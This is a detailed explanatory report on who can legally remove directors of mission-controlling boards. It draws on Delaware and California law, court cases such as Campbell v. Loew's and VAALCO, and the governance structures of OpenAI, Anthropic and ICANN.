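# Who can remove the directors of a board that controls a company's mission

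## What it means to remove a director, and who might hold the power

A corporation acts through its board of directors, a small group of people who are legally responsible for how the company conducts its business. Removing a director means that someone else with the legal power to do so ends that director's term early. In an ordinary company the stockholders hold that power, which gives directors a strong reason to look after the stockholders' money. A few companies instead have a mission-controlling board, which is a board or body of trustees that legally controls the company and owes its duty to a stated purpose.

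The best-known examples are two developers of artificial intelligence (AI). A nonprofit corporation, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of the directors. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law settles most questions about who sits on their boards and who can remove directors. Both have their headquarters in California. That state's attorney general, who enforces the duties of charities on the public's behalf, also has a say over OpenAI's nonprofit.

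### Directors, officers and the people who choose them

A director has one vote on the board and no individual authority to run the company. Officers, such as the chief executive and the president, run it. In the announcement of its trust, Anthropic describes the usual chain, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team, which hires and manages the employees.

A stockholder owns shares and, in most companies, votes them to elect directors. A nonprofit corporation has no owners, but it may have members, whose voting rights are like those of stockholders and often include the right to elect and remove directors. The word "member" can be confusing, because a "board member" is a director, and someone who pays yearly dues to a museum is usually a member without a vote. Many nonprofits have no voting members, and their sitting directors choose their own successors, which makes the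 board self-perpetuating. A trustee holds property or powers under a trust and must use them as its terms direct. Anthropic's trustees, who act from outside the board, hold stock in the company and vote it to choose directors.

Firing a chief executive is different from removing a director, though the two are easy to confuse because one person often holds both posts. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them by an ordinary vote, even if the company then owes severance. Directors get their seats from whoever elects them, and in an ordinary company the other directors cannot remove them. A chief executive fired by the board can therefore remain a director. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that Sam Altman was both chief executive and a director of OpenAI when the board fired him in November 2023, and that he returned five days later as chief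 executive without a board seat.

The same distinction limits Anthropic's trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can only change directors, and the board would then have to vote on whether to dismiss him. Before the company sold shares to the public, the trustees also could not remove Amodei from the board. Holders of common stock filled his seat and one other, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

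### Five ways a seat empties

Removal without cause requires no reason, only a vote by the people who hold the power. Removal for cause is possible only on serious grounds, such as fraud or breach of duty, and usually after notice and a chance to answer. Directors who can be removed without cause keep their seats only as long as the people with that power are content, so limiting removal to cause allows directors to make unpopular decisions and stay.

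Resignation is the director's own act, but a director may resign freely or after being told what would happen if they stayed. The public record often looks the same in both cases.

Non-renewal happens when a term ends and whoever has the power to fill the seat chooses someone else. It requires no accusation or removal vote, and it is a stronger check when terms are short. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so each can be replaced annually, whatever protection the trust agreement gives them during the term. The company's directors may one day serve three-year terms. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered terms. Voters relying on non-renewal alone would then need two rounds of elections to replace a majority.

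A director is disqualified when they stop meeting a condition for holding the seat. The condition may come from statute or the organization's bylaws, and a criminal conviction is a common ground for disqualification. Some rules vacate the seat at once, while others leave it to the board to declare the seat vacant. A judge can also order a director's removal, but only after someone with the legal right to sue has brought a case and proved it.

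An empty seat also shifts power among the remaining directors until somebody fills it. Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not named a replacement. loops worked out the effect from the company's certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out each class of stock and its votes. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats. With one of those four empty, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, and the chief executive would normally have the deciding vote in a tie. The trust's appointees had lost their majority without anyone being removed. A power to remove directors is therefore much weaker if its holder cannot, or does not, fill the resulting vacancies.

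### Why investors usually hold the power

Stockholders put up the money and are paid last if the company fails, which is the traditional reason for letting them choose the board. Anthropic says that under the default rules, stockholders elect directors, may remove them and can sue them for breach of duty, and that companies often pay directors in stock, which ties the directors' wealth to the share price. Only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors; customers, neighbors and the general public do not.

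In startups, the stockholders who matter are often a handful of venture capital firms. Fan and Nguyen describe how these firms insist on board seats as a condition of investing, to reduce their risk. Control of the board lets them influence the hiring and firing of managers, the budget and the sale of the company. In one case they cite, the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% of the startup NetScaler, while the founder ended up with 3%. Investors with that much voting power rarely need to use it, because directors know they could be voted out.

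A company can loosen its directors' duty to stockholders by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. According to Gadinis, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to stockholders because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations.

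The directors would still have had to survive the next election. PBC status changes what directors may consider, but stockholders who dislike a public-spirited decision can still replace the people who made it. Anthropic said it went further because the PBC form permits directors to serve the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone besides stockholders. The company expected AI to cause unusually large harms and benefits for people who have no contract with the company, from national security risks to economic disruption. It wanted a majority of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake.

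### The dilemma, and the possible removers

Taking the power to remove directors away from investors leaves open who should have it. Suppose a director votes to hold back a profitable AI model because it did badly on safety tests. If investors can remove that director without cause, they can override the mission once it costs them money. If nobody can remove directors, that director is protected, but so is a colleague who never reads the test results or who has come to care more about the company's growth than its mission. Whoever can remove a careless director can also remove a conscientious one, because the holder of the power judges which directors are careless.

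Allowing removal only for cause protects directors who make honest decisions that investors hate, while still letting them be removed for fraud. It does little about a director who is merely weak or who reads the mission in a way that suits management, since poor judgment seldom counts as cause. The other obvious answer is to give the power to a separate body committed to the mission, but that body may also need correcting, so somebody has to be able to remove its members.

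The organizations in the table show the main places where founders and lawmakers have put the power.

| Possible remover | How it acts | A real organization |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders or members | They vote, usually by the same count that elects directors | NetScaler, with one investor owning 60% |
| Fellow directors | The rest of the board votes, where law and bylaws allow it | OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board dropped Altman in 2023 |
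| A nonprofit parent | The parent's board uses special shares in the company it controls | OpenAI Group, the company under the OpenAI Foundation |
| A trust | Trustees vote special shares | Anthropic |
| A court or attorney general | A judge orders removal, often at an attorney general's request | The OpenAI Foundation, under the eye of two states' attorneys general |

One company can appear in several rows because control often comes in layers. A parent's board may be able to remove a subsidiary's directors, and a court may be the only body that can remove the parent's directors.

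### OpenAI and Anthropic in outline

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Until October 2025 the nonprofit, under the legal name OpenAI, Inc., governed that subsidiary directly. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's plans to restructure, stressed in an appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the nonprofit had full management control of the operating company, and that the two officials had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions. Investors in the subsidiary had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, but after the board fired Altman in November 2023, most of its remaining members left within days.

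On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced a new structure in which its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the board through special voting rights attached to its Class N stock, rather than through its 26% stake, which would not ordinarily be enough. Those rights let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. It is less clear whether the Foundation alone can remove them. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint directors, but does not use the word "sole" for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain reads the removal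 power as one that others may share.

The overlap between the two boards complicates the Foundation's power to remove directors more than the wording of that power does. The Foundation had eight directors when the new structure took effect, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI said the overlap was partly meant to avoid "fragmented governance," and it promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Even then, six of the eight people with the power to remove OpenAI Group's directors would be deciding about themselves and their closest colleagues. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also complains that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. That judgment about character could change with the membership, but the overlap weakens the Foundation as a check on the company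 whoever the directors are.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for as long as its trust has existed, and it remained one when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The trust has five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The trust exercises this authority through Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company, holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to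 control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The word "generally" matters because the trustees, acting alone, can remove only three of the seven directors. According to La Nación, the trust fills three seats directly, other stockholders fill three, and the trust nominates a candidate for the seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders expect to control, must consent before that seventh director can be seated or removed. Gadinis also concludes that the trust may be unable to remove a majority if it disagrees with the company's direction.

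The trustees elect their own successors, but Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together now have the votes to overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

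## Removal by stockholders or members, with and without cause

Under section 141(k) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors may remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". The section makes exceptions for staggered boards and cumulative voting, and sets a separate rule for directors elected by a single class of stock. Founders who want to protect a mission-minded director from investors have to use those provisions, because Delaware judges have refused to add exceptions.

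### A majority needs no reason

Removal takes a majority of all the shares that could vote, whether or not their holders take part. In a company with 10 million voting shares, more than 5 million must favor removal, so if the holders of only 7 million shares respond, about 71% of those shares must support it. An ordinary election of directors is easier to win because the candidates with the most votes normally take the seats, even when turnout is low. Where some shares carry extra votes, Delaware counts votes instead of shares. Anthropic's Founder LLC, with its 50.1%, would therefore meet the default threshold alone for the directors it votes on.

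The same rule applies to public benefit corporations. The rule was not always the law. In *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated*, Chancellor Seitz (1957) found nothing in the statute of the time that let stockholders remove directors. He reasoned that they must have an inherent power to do so, because otherwise a director who embezzled from the company could stay in office. But he had to decide only whether they could remove a director for cause. The legislature later wrote the broader power, to remove directors with or without cause, into section 141(k).

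### The exception for staggered boards

On an ordinary board, every director faces election each year. A staggered board, which Delaware lawyers call a classified board, has two or three groups of directors whose terms end in different years. With three groups, each director serves three years. Stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) allows removal without cause.

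Without the exception, stockholders could remove directors without cause before their long terms ended. Scanlon's *Corporations* summarizes a case from before the modern statute, *Essential Enterprises v. Automatic Steel Products* (1960), in which a company's charter set up three groups of directors and its bylaws let stockholders remove directors without cause. Stockholders used the bylaw to remove three directors in the middle of their terms. The court held the removals improper because the bylaw was inconsistent with the charter.

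Even an investor with 60% of the shares therefore can't remove directors before their terms end, unless the directors commit serious misconduct. Anthropic's planned staggered board could protect its directors in the same way, depending on the charter.

Directors lose this protection if the company abolishes their staggered terms. In *Roven v. Cotter*, Citadel's board recommended that stockholders abolish the staggered terms and then remove directors without cause. Roven sued, arguing that the directors still sat on a staggered board and that stockholders could remove them only for cause. The Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most disputes about corporate control, ruled against him. Directors have no personal right to finish their terms if the company validly changes the rule that set them.

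### The exception for cumulative voting

In ordinary voting, a stockholder with 51% of the shares can fill every seat, because each share carries one vote per seat and the majority wins each seat separately. Cumulative voting lets a stockholder cast all of their votes for one candidate.

In a company with 1,000 shares that elects its five directors together by cumulative voting, each share carries five votes, which can all go to one candidate. A minority stockholder with 200 shares gives all 1,000 of its votes to one candidate. To keep that candidate off the board, the majority stockholder would have to give more than 1,000 votes to each of five other candidates, or more than 5,000 in all. Its 800 shares carry only 4,000 votes, so the minority stockholder elects one director.

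A month later the majority tries to remove that director. Under the default rule, its 800 shares would outvote the minority's 200, and the majority could undo the result of cumulative voting. Section 141(k) therefore keeps the director in office if the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director in a cumulative election of the entire board. The 200 shares were enough to elect the director, so they are enough to block the removal.

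The smallest block of shares that can prevent a director's removal is the first whole number greater than *V* ÷ (*D* + 1), where *V* is the number of shares voting and *D* is the number of seats. In the example, with 1,000 shares voting and five seats, 1,000 ÷ 6 is about 166.7, so the block is 167 shares. With nine seats, it falls to 101. If the nine directors are also staggered in three groups of three, *D* counts only the seats in the director's own group, and the block rises to 251.

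The test applies only when stockholders try to remove less than the entire board, so the majority could avoid it by removing all five directors and holding a new election. The minority could then cumulate its votes again and re-elect the same person. The test also does not prevent removal for cause. Cumulative voting does not reliably protect a mission, because it helps a director only if enough stockholders still support that director.

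### Directors whom one class elects

A charter can give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. An investor with 99% of the common stock cannot vote out a director elected by the holder of a single special share. This is the provision that matters most for OpenAI Group's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock. It allows removal at will, but only by an organization or a group of trustees with a mission. The charter can also give these directors longer terms, or more than one vote each.

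The class rule refers only to removal without cause, so on a plain reading, a majority of all the voting stock could still remove a class-elected director for cause. Ordinary investors could then remove a director who stole from the company even if the holder of the special shares did nothing, but they would have to show grounds that a court would accept.

### How the rule works in a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no stock, so section 141(j) of the Delaware statute applies the rule to members instead of stockholders, and to memberships instead of shares. If a Delaware nonprofit has 300 voting members, 151 of them can remove a director without giving a reason. If a nonprofit's directors are its only members, the board itself votes on removals.

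The substitution applies "except as may be otherwise provided by the certificate of incorporation", which appears to give nonprofits more freedom than stock companies have. For example, a nonprofit's charter could limit removal to cause even if all the directors serve one-year terms.

California's rules on removing directors apply to many mission-driven nonprofits incorporated there, but not to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a Delaware corporation. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5222*, removal without cause at a nonprofit with fewer than 50 members must be approved by a majority of all members. At a larger nonprofit it must be approved by "the members", which, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* explains, typically means a majority of those who attend or send a proxy to a meeting with a quorum. A group with 10,000 members and a quorum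 of 500 could remove a director with 251 votes. The blog advises leaving any reasons out of the minutes, since members don't have to state or prove them.

The California section protects minorities in much the same way as Delaware's. If a class of members or a regional chapter elects a director, only that class or chapter can vote to remove the director without cause. Reducing the number of seats also does not remove a director before the end of the term unless the change specifically provides for that person's removal.

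Another California provision covers a "designator", a person or body that chooses a director without being a member. A designator can normally remove its own choice without cause, and nobody else can remove that director without cause unless the designator consents in writing. This lets an organization give an outside body power over its board without the other rights of membership.

### Written consent

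A stockholders' meeting can take months to convene. In the fight over Loew's, a film company, the president sent a notice on July 29, 1957, calling a meeting for September 12. The court then had the meeting postponed until October 15 so that it could consider the legal questions.

Delaware stockholders can usually avoid the wait by acting by written consent, unless the charter forbids it. The removal takes effect when holders with enough votes have signed and delivered their consents. This takes no more votes than a meeting would, since section 141(k) already requires a majority of all available votes. Gathering the signatures can take weeks at a company with thousands of stockholders, but a holder who controls the vote alone can finish in a day.

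According to Vice Chancellor Noble's 2015 opinion in *Gorman v. Salamone*, John Gorman could vote a majority of both classes of stock at the financial firm Westech Capital. On July 7, 2014, he tried to use written consents to change the bylaws, remove the chief executive, Gary Salamone, take the job himself and fill the board seat he would be leaving. Salamone refused to go, and Noble later held that the consents had no effect. Gorman could not remove an officer by consent, but he could have removed a director that way if he had the votes.

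A nonprofit parent or trust that holds every share of a special class is in a position similar to Gorman's. If its own rules allow one person to sign for it, that person can remove a director with one signature, without a meeting where the director could respond.

### Terms that courts have struck down

VAALCO Energy had a staggered board until 2009, when it returned to annual elections but kept the charter and bylaw provisions that allowed removal only for cause (Boiron and Werrett, 2016). In November 2015, a group of dissatisfied investors, including Group 42 and Bradley Radoff, started seeking written consents from stockholders, according to Olshan's *Delaware Right to Remove Directors*. VAALCO's board announced that any attempt to remove directors would be void.

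Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster sided with the stockholders on December 21. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified* (2016) explains that the statute lets a majority remove directors with or without cause, which Laster called "the rule." The only exceptions are for companies with staggered boards or cumulative voting, and VAALCO had neither.

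VAALCO's position could have worked only if section 141(k) were a default that companies could replace with their own terms. Laster rejected that view, and *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) quotes him as calling the section a "legislative statement of what Delaware law permits". It made no difference that stockholders could read the charter when they bought their shares. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) notes that the ruling covered the charter provision as well as the bylaw. VAALCO's drafting was not unusual, as Boiron and Werrett put the number of public Delaware companies with similar invalid terms at more than 175.

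The case means that a founder cannot protect a mission by giving an ordinary company with annual elections a charter that lets investors remove directors only for cause. The founder has to stagger the directors' terms or give a separate class of stock the right to elect those directors.

The bylaws of Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, required the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve the removal of a director. In *Frechter v. Zier*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2017) of the Court of Chancery held the bylaw invalid. If the statute lets the holders of a majority remove a director, a bylaw cannot stop the holders of 60% from doing so. Bylaws can set the vote required for many kinds of business, but not for an action whose vote the statute has already fixed.

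A charter, however, can require a two-thirds vote to remove a director, because section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware statute allows a charter to demand a larger vote than the statute otherwise would. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017), in *Frechter v. Zier*, stress that the bylaw was meant to impose the higher vote on its own, and they treat the decision as guidance on which supermajority rules have to be in the charter. Under a two-thirds rule, anyone with slightly more than a third of the votes can block a removal, so founders who hold that much could keep a director in office against the wishes of all the other investors.

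*Gorman v. Salamone* concerned Gorman's new bylaw, which let Westech's stockholders dismiss officers without cause and required the board to carry out their decision immediately. Westech's bylaws already gave its chief executive a seat on the board, so dismissing Salamone from that job would also have removed him as a director. Gorman argued that the new bylaw was only procedural. Noble disagreed, because choosing who runs the company is among a board's most important business decisions, and the statute leaves the management of the business to the board. The bylaw might also have forced directors to dismiss an officer whom their duties required them to keep. Noble also foresaw that the stockholders and the board could repeatedly replace each other's choice of chief executive.

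He told majority stockholders to use their votes to change the board instead. That may not have been easy for Gorman, because a voting agreement governed how Westech's directors were chosen and had already led to one lawsuit. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* adds that a charter can expressly reserve the removal of officers for stockholders, though a bylaw cannot.

The table collects the differences between the two documents for a Delaware stock company.

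| Provision | In the charter | In a bylaw alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote to remove a director | Valid | Invalid |
| Removal only for cause, with annual elections and no cumulative voting | Invalid | Invalid |
| Staggered terms | Valid | Valid if it is an initial bylaw or one that stockholders adopted |
| Removal without cause despite staggered terms | Valid | Invalid |
| A right for one class of stock to elect certain directors | Valid | Invalid |
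| A right for stockholders to dismiss officers | Valid if express | Invalid if it overrides the board |

A charter is also harder to change than bylaws. Stockholders can usually amend the bylaws on their own, as Gorman tried to do in a day. Most charter amendments need the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so investors who want to weaken a protection in the charter will ordinarily need the approval of the directors it protects.

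### What counts as cause

Section 141(k) does not define cause. The leading discussion is still Seitz's opinion in the Loew's case, which arose from a split between the company's president, Joseph Vogel, and a director, Joseph Tomlinson. In February 1957 the two sides agreed on a board of thirteen, with six directors from each side and one neutral director. By the end of July four directors had resigned, leaving five on Tomlinson's side and four on Vogel's. A quorum required seven directors, so neither side could hold a valid board meeting without the other. Vogel asked the stockholders to remove Tomlinson and an ally, Stanley Meyer, for cause.

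His letter to stockholders accused the pair of refusing to cooperate with his plan to rebuild the company and of trying to take control of it. Seitz held that neither accusation was cause, and he regarded the pursuit of control as a legitimate part of corporate life. The letter also accused them of moving into the company's building with lawyers and accountants, demanding records going back 20 years, being rude to the staff and sending a stream of unfounded charges. Seitz accepted that a planned campaign of harassment could be cause if it became deliberately obstructive and placed a real burden on the company. A director may inspect the books and ask questions, but at some point doing so no longer serves the director's duties. Seitz did not decide whether Tomlinson and Meyer had reached that point.

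His clearer examples of cause were embezzlement and giving the company's trade secrets to a competitor. Together, the examples suggest that cause requires serious harm or disloyalty to the company, and that having the wrong opinion or annoying its president is not enough.

Even with good grounds, the stockholders must give the director specific charges, adequate notice and a full opportunity to answer before the vote. Seitz did not insist on the formality of a trial, and he accepted Vogel's letter as notice of the charges, but he was stricter about the chance to answer. Most stockholders in a large company vote by proxy, which means they authorize someone else, often weeks before the meeting, to cast their votes. A speech at the meeting comes too late to influence them. The director's defense must therefore reach stockholders before or along with the first request for proxies to remove that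 director, and the company must pay for sending it.

Vogel's side had sent stockholders only its own accusations and refused to give the Tomlinson directors the stockholder list. Neither its offer in court to mail their material nor the option of copying out some 26,000 names by hand gave them a proper opportunity to respond. Seitz barred the company from counting the proxies for the two removals, even though he had found one of the charges legally sufficient.

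Ralph Campbell, a stockholder, brought the case, and Seitz held that he did not have to wait for the vote. A court can step in early if the charges or the procedure are plainly defective, although it will normally leave disputes over the evidence until later. This gives a director some protection against being voted out and then vindicated only after a successor has taken part in important decisions.

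The procedure also makes a quick written consent poorly suited to removal for cause. Seitz's opinion covers proxies, not consents, but signing a removal before hearing from the director creates the same unfairness he objected to.

California gives nonprofit boards a much shorter and more definite list. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5221*, the board may declare a director's seat vacant in these circumstances:

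- A final court order has declared the director to be of unsound mind.
- The director has been convicted of a felony.
- A court has finally determined that the director breached certain statutory duties, including those covering care and self-dealing.
- The director has missed a set number of meetings, if the bylaws made that a ground for removal when the director was elected.
- The director no longer meets a qualification that was already in force when the current term began.

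Almost every ground on this list can be checked against a document. The board can remove a director for breach of duty only after a court has found the breach. It cannot add a qualification in the middle of a director's term in order to remove that director. Only directors who meet all the required qualifications may vote on whether another director has failed one. Because the grounds are so precise, a director may do a good deal of damage before any of them applies.

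### The director who delays a profitable release

In the earlier example, a director votes to hold back a profitable AI model because of its safety tests. Suppose the delay lasts six months and costs the company $500 million. The chief executive and most of the investors think that the model is safe enough and that releasing it would better serve the company's mission. They want the director removed for cause.

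The vote itself would almost certainly not qualify as cause. The complaint is that the director will not support management's plan, and Seitz held that a lack of cooperation was insufficient. If trying to take control of a whole company is a legitimate aim, trying to delay one of its products should be too. The director's case is even stronger at a public benefit corporation, where directors have a duty to consider people other than stockholders.

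The director's conduct around the vote could change the answer. Asking to see the test results is part of the job, but sending them to a competitor would closely resemble Seitz's example of betraying trade secrets. Demanding thousands of old records and making new accusations against the engineers every day to stop work might amount to harassment. Staying away from meetings to deprive the board of a quorum is harder to classify. Seitz refused to order Vogel's allies to attend because a stockholder vote was coming and they were trying to stop the other side from using chance resignations to win control. But he acknowledged that an organized boycott might be improper in other circumstances.

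A director who openly refused to pursue the mission at all would also be more exposed to removal than one who disagreed about how to pursue it. The line between the two may be hard to draw when a mission is as broad as making sure that AI benefits humanity. Seitz's decision concerned Loew's, a film company with no such mission to interpret, so a modern court could distinguish it. California's list leaves less room for interpretation because it does not include a vote to delay a release. A director could be removed under that section for such a vote only if a court had first found a breach of duty.

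The same reasoning protects a director who votes to release the model in spite of the test results, short of disloyalty or extreme carelessness.

This helps only where the law or the charter requires cause. In a company with annual elections and ordinary voting, whoever holds a majority of the votes for a director's seat can remove that director the next day without citing the model or any other reason.

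### ICANN's community power

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, has one of the most elaborate removal systems of any nonprofit. It is a California corporation without legal members. Its oversight changed in 2016, when a contract with the US government ended. According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*, the transition's planners wanted to give outsiders enforceable powers over the board without turning ICANN into a mass-membership organization.

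The Empowered Community, a separate nonprofit association, was created as ICANN's sole designator. It consists of five bodies, which represent regional address registries, managers of country-code domains, groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. It formally appoints 15 of ICANN's 16 voting directors, and the remaining seat belongs to ICANN's president. A nominating committee chooses eight of the 15, and four of the five bodies choose the other seven.

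Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, how a director can be removed depends on who nominated them. The body that nominated one of the seven can remove that director without cause by a three-quarters majority, counted under its own rules. An individual starts the process with a petition, which the body has 21 days to accept or reject. Before deciding, it must invite the director to discuss the petition. If the body accepts it, a public forum follows, then a week for written comments and up to 21 days for a decision. The process can take up to about ten weeks, or longer if the forum waits for ICANN's next public meeting. A director who survives the decision cannot face another such petition during the same term.

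To remove a director chosen by the nominating committee, one community body must accept the petition and at least one more must support it before the matter can go to a forum and then to a community-wide decision. Recalling the entire board, except the president, is harder. One body must accept the petition, and at least two others must support it within seven days of the end of the petition period. BTW Media reports that, after a forum that includes at least one face-to-face meeting, the recall needs the support of four of the five bodies, with no more than one objecting.

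ICANN's directors can also remove a fellow director without cause by a vote of three-quarters of all the directors, or 12 of 16. California law requires the designator's consent to such a removal, so the bylaws direct the Empowered Community to consent without deliberation. The three-quarters requirement does not apply when the board removes a director on grounds similar to the first three on California's list.

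Two rules address problems that can make a removal power useless in practice. Before taking a seat, every director except the president signs a letter accepting that the Empowered Community can remove them at any time and for any reason. The letter includes an irrevocable resignation that takes effect automatically once the removal is final, so a director has little basis for refusing to leave, as Salamone did at Westech. If the community recalls the whole board, it must name interim directors at the same time, so that the president does not govern alone. The interim directors serve until the community appoints permanent successors, which it must do within 120 days.

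These thresholds come from the bylaws as amended in November 2023. The amendments the board approved in May 2026 concern other parts of the bylaws, according to Jeffrey's (2026) notice to the community.

The Empowered Community does not appear to have removed a director or recalled the board. BTW Media's account of its activities up to July 2026 describes routine appointments and approvals of bylaw changes, but no removals. It also describes two attempts by the body for individual users, in June 2025 and June 2026, to challenge decisions about delayed reviews of ICANN's performance. Each attempt needed the support of just one more body to proceed and did not get it. In 2025 the managers of country-code domains said they shared the concern about delays but disagreed about the remedy. A board recall would need two supporting bodies at the same stage and much broader agreement at the end. BTW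 Media thinks the powers may still deter serious misconduct, which a count of removals would not show.

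## Removal by fellow directors on a self-perpetuating board

An outside body can vote out ICANN's directors, at least on paper. A self-perpetuating board has no outside electorate, so only the other directors could vote a director out. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another, but a nonprofit can give its directors that power, and OpenAI's nonprofit did.

### Why directors cannot normally remove each other

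Delaware courts have held since 1922 that directors may not remove a fellow director. Stockholders choose directors, and a board that ended a colleague's term early would override their choice. When the legislature added section 141(k) in 1974, it gave stockholders the power of removal and did not mention the board. Two experts on the statute, Samuel Arsht and Lewis Black, wrote that year that the drafters left directors out on purpose.

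Vice Chancellor Strine (2000), in *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network, Inc*, relied on their account in a dispute at a small broadcaster of educational seminars. Christine Rohe and Constance Rohe Saxman were co-founders, officers and two of the company's seven directors. In February 2000 the other five directors dismissed both women as officers, accusing them of charging personal expenses to the company and granting improper raises. The five had no power to remove the women from the board, however, so they had to call a stockholders' meeting. An investor and the third founder together held just over half the votes there, and the stockholders removed both women in May.

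The company's bylaws also let a majority of the board declare a seat vacant if a court found the director incompetent or convicted the director of a crime involving moral turpitude. Strine knew of no Delaware authority for removing directors that way. He contrasted the bylaw, which said the board "may declare" a vacancy and so would have left the decision to the directors, with a clause under which a seat empties automatically when a director stops meeting a qualification. He also cited doubt expressed in a leading treatise about whether even a charter could let directors of a stock company remove each other.

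Directors also cannot remove fellow directors by shrinking the board. If three of five directors amend the bylaws to leave only three seats, the other two remain on the board. Delaware courts treat such an amendment as void, because a director's term ends only through resignation, removal or the election of a successor.

A stock company's board can still ask the stockholders to remove a director. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* adds that threatening to do so, or to sue, often persuades the director to step down. But the board has to be honest about who wants the removal. In *Dalby v. Kastner*, decided in August 2025, the Court of Chancery undid a removal that stockholders had approved. They had been misled into thinking a neutral stockholder was behind it, when that stockholder was a front for management and a faction of the board.

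### How a nonprofit can give directors the power

One of the two ways a Delaware nonprofit can let its directors remove each other is to make them its only members. Section 141(k) gives members the power to remove directors, so the directors can vote as members to remove a colleague, which they could not do as directors.

The other way is for a nonprofit to exclude section 141(k) in its certificate of incorporation, as section 141(j) allows, and then give the board the power to remove directors. In *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), Vice Chancellor Glasscock upheld a removal on that basis at the Sudan Relief Fund, a charity that had raised more than $25 million. Its directors were its members, but the bylaws gave members no vote except where the law required one. The certificate excluded section 141(k), and a bylaw let two-thirds of the directors in office remove a fellow director with or without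 cause.

### OpenAI's bylaws as filed in 2017

OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation, made its directors its members. When it registered as a charity, it had to send its founding documents to California's attorney general. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) therefore includes the December 2015 certificate of incorporation and the bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016.

Article II of the bylaws makes the directors in office the members. Anyone elected to the board becomes a member, and anyone who leaves it for any reason immediately stops being one. Article III gives the members the "exclusive right" to remove a director, and exclusive rights to elect directors, set the size of the board and amend the bylaws. Article IV, section 5 lets the members remove any director at any time, with or without cause. The board, acting as a board, can remove a director only if the certificate permits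 it, and the certificate contains no such permission.

The members and directors are the same people, but they follow different procedures in each role. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. A director who refuses to sign can therefore force a meeting, and everyone must be notified of it by phone or email at least 48 hours ahead. Members can act without a meeting if a majority sign, and they do not have to give prior notice. A director may learn of a plan to remove them only after the others have delivered their signatures and the removal has taken effect.

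The registration form lists three directors in August 2017: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark, who was then OpenAI's president. Any two of them could have removed the third with their signatures.

The members had probably amended these bylaws before November 2023. The 2016 text allowed at most seven directors, and OpenAI had nine at the start of 2023. The members could have raised the limit without changing the removal clauses, but they may have changed those too. The vote counts that follow therefore apply to the bylaws as filed in 2017.

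### The certificate's "no members" clause

The seventh article of OpenAI's certificate states that the corporation "shall not have any members," but the bylaws name members and give them almost all the power over who sits on the board. Section 109(b) of the Delaware statute prohibits bylaws from contradicting the certificate.

A director fighting removal could argue that nobody had the power to remove them. If the certificate prevails, the argument would go, the corporation has no members to exercise the members' power of removal, and the board has no such power because the certificate does not grant it one.

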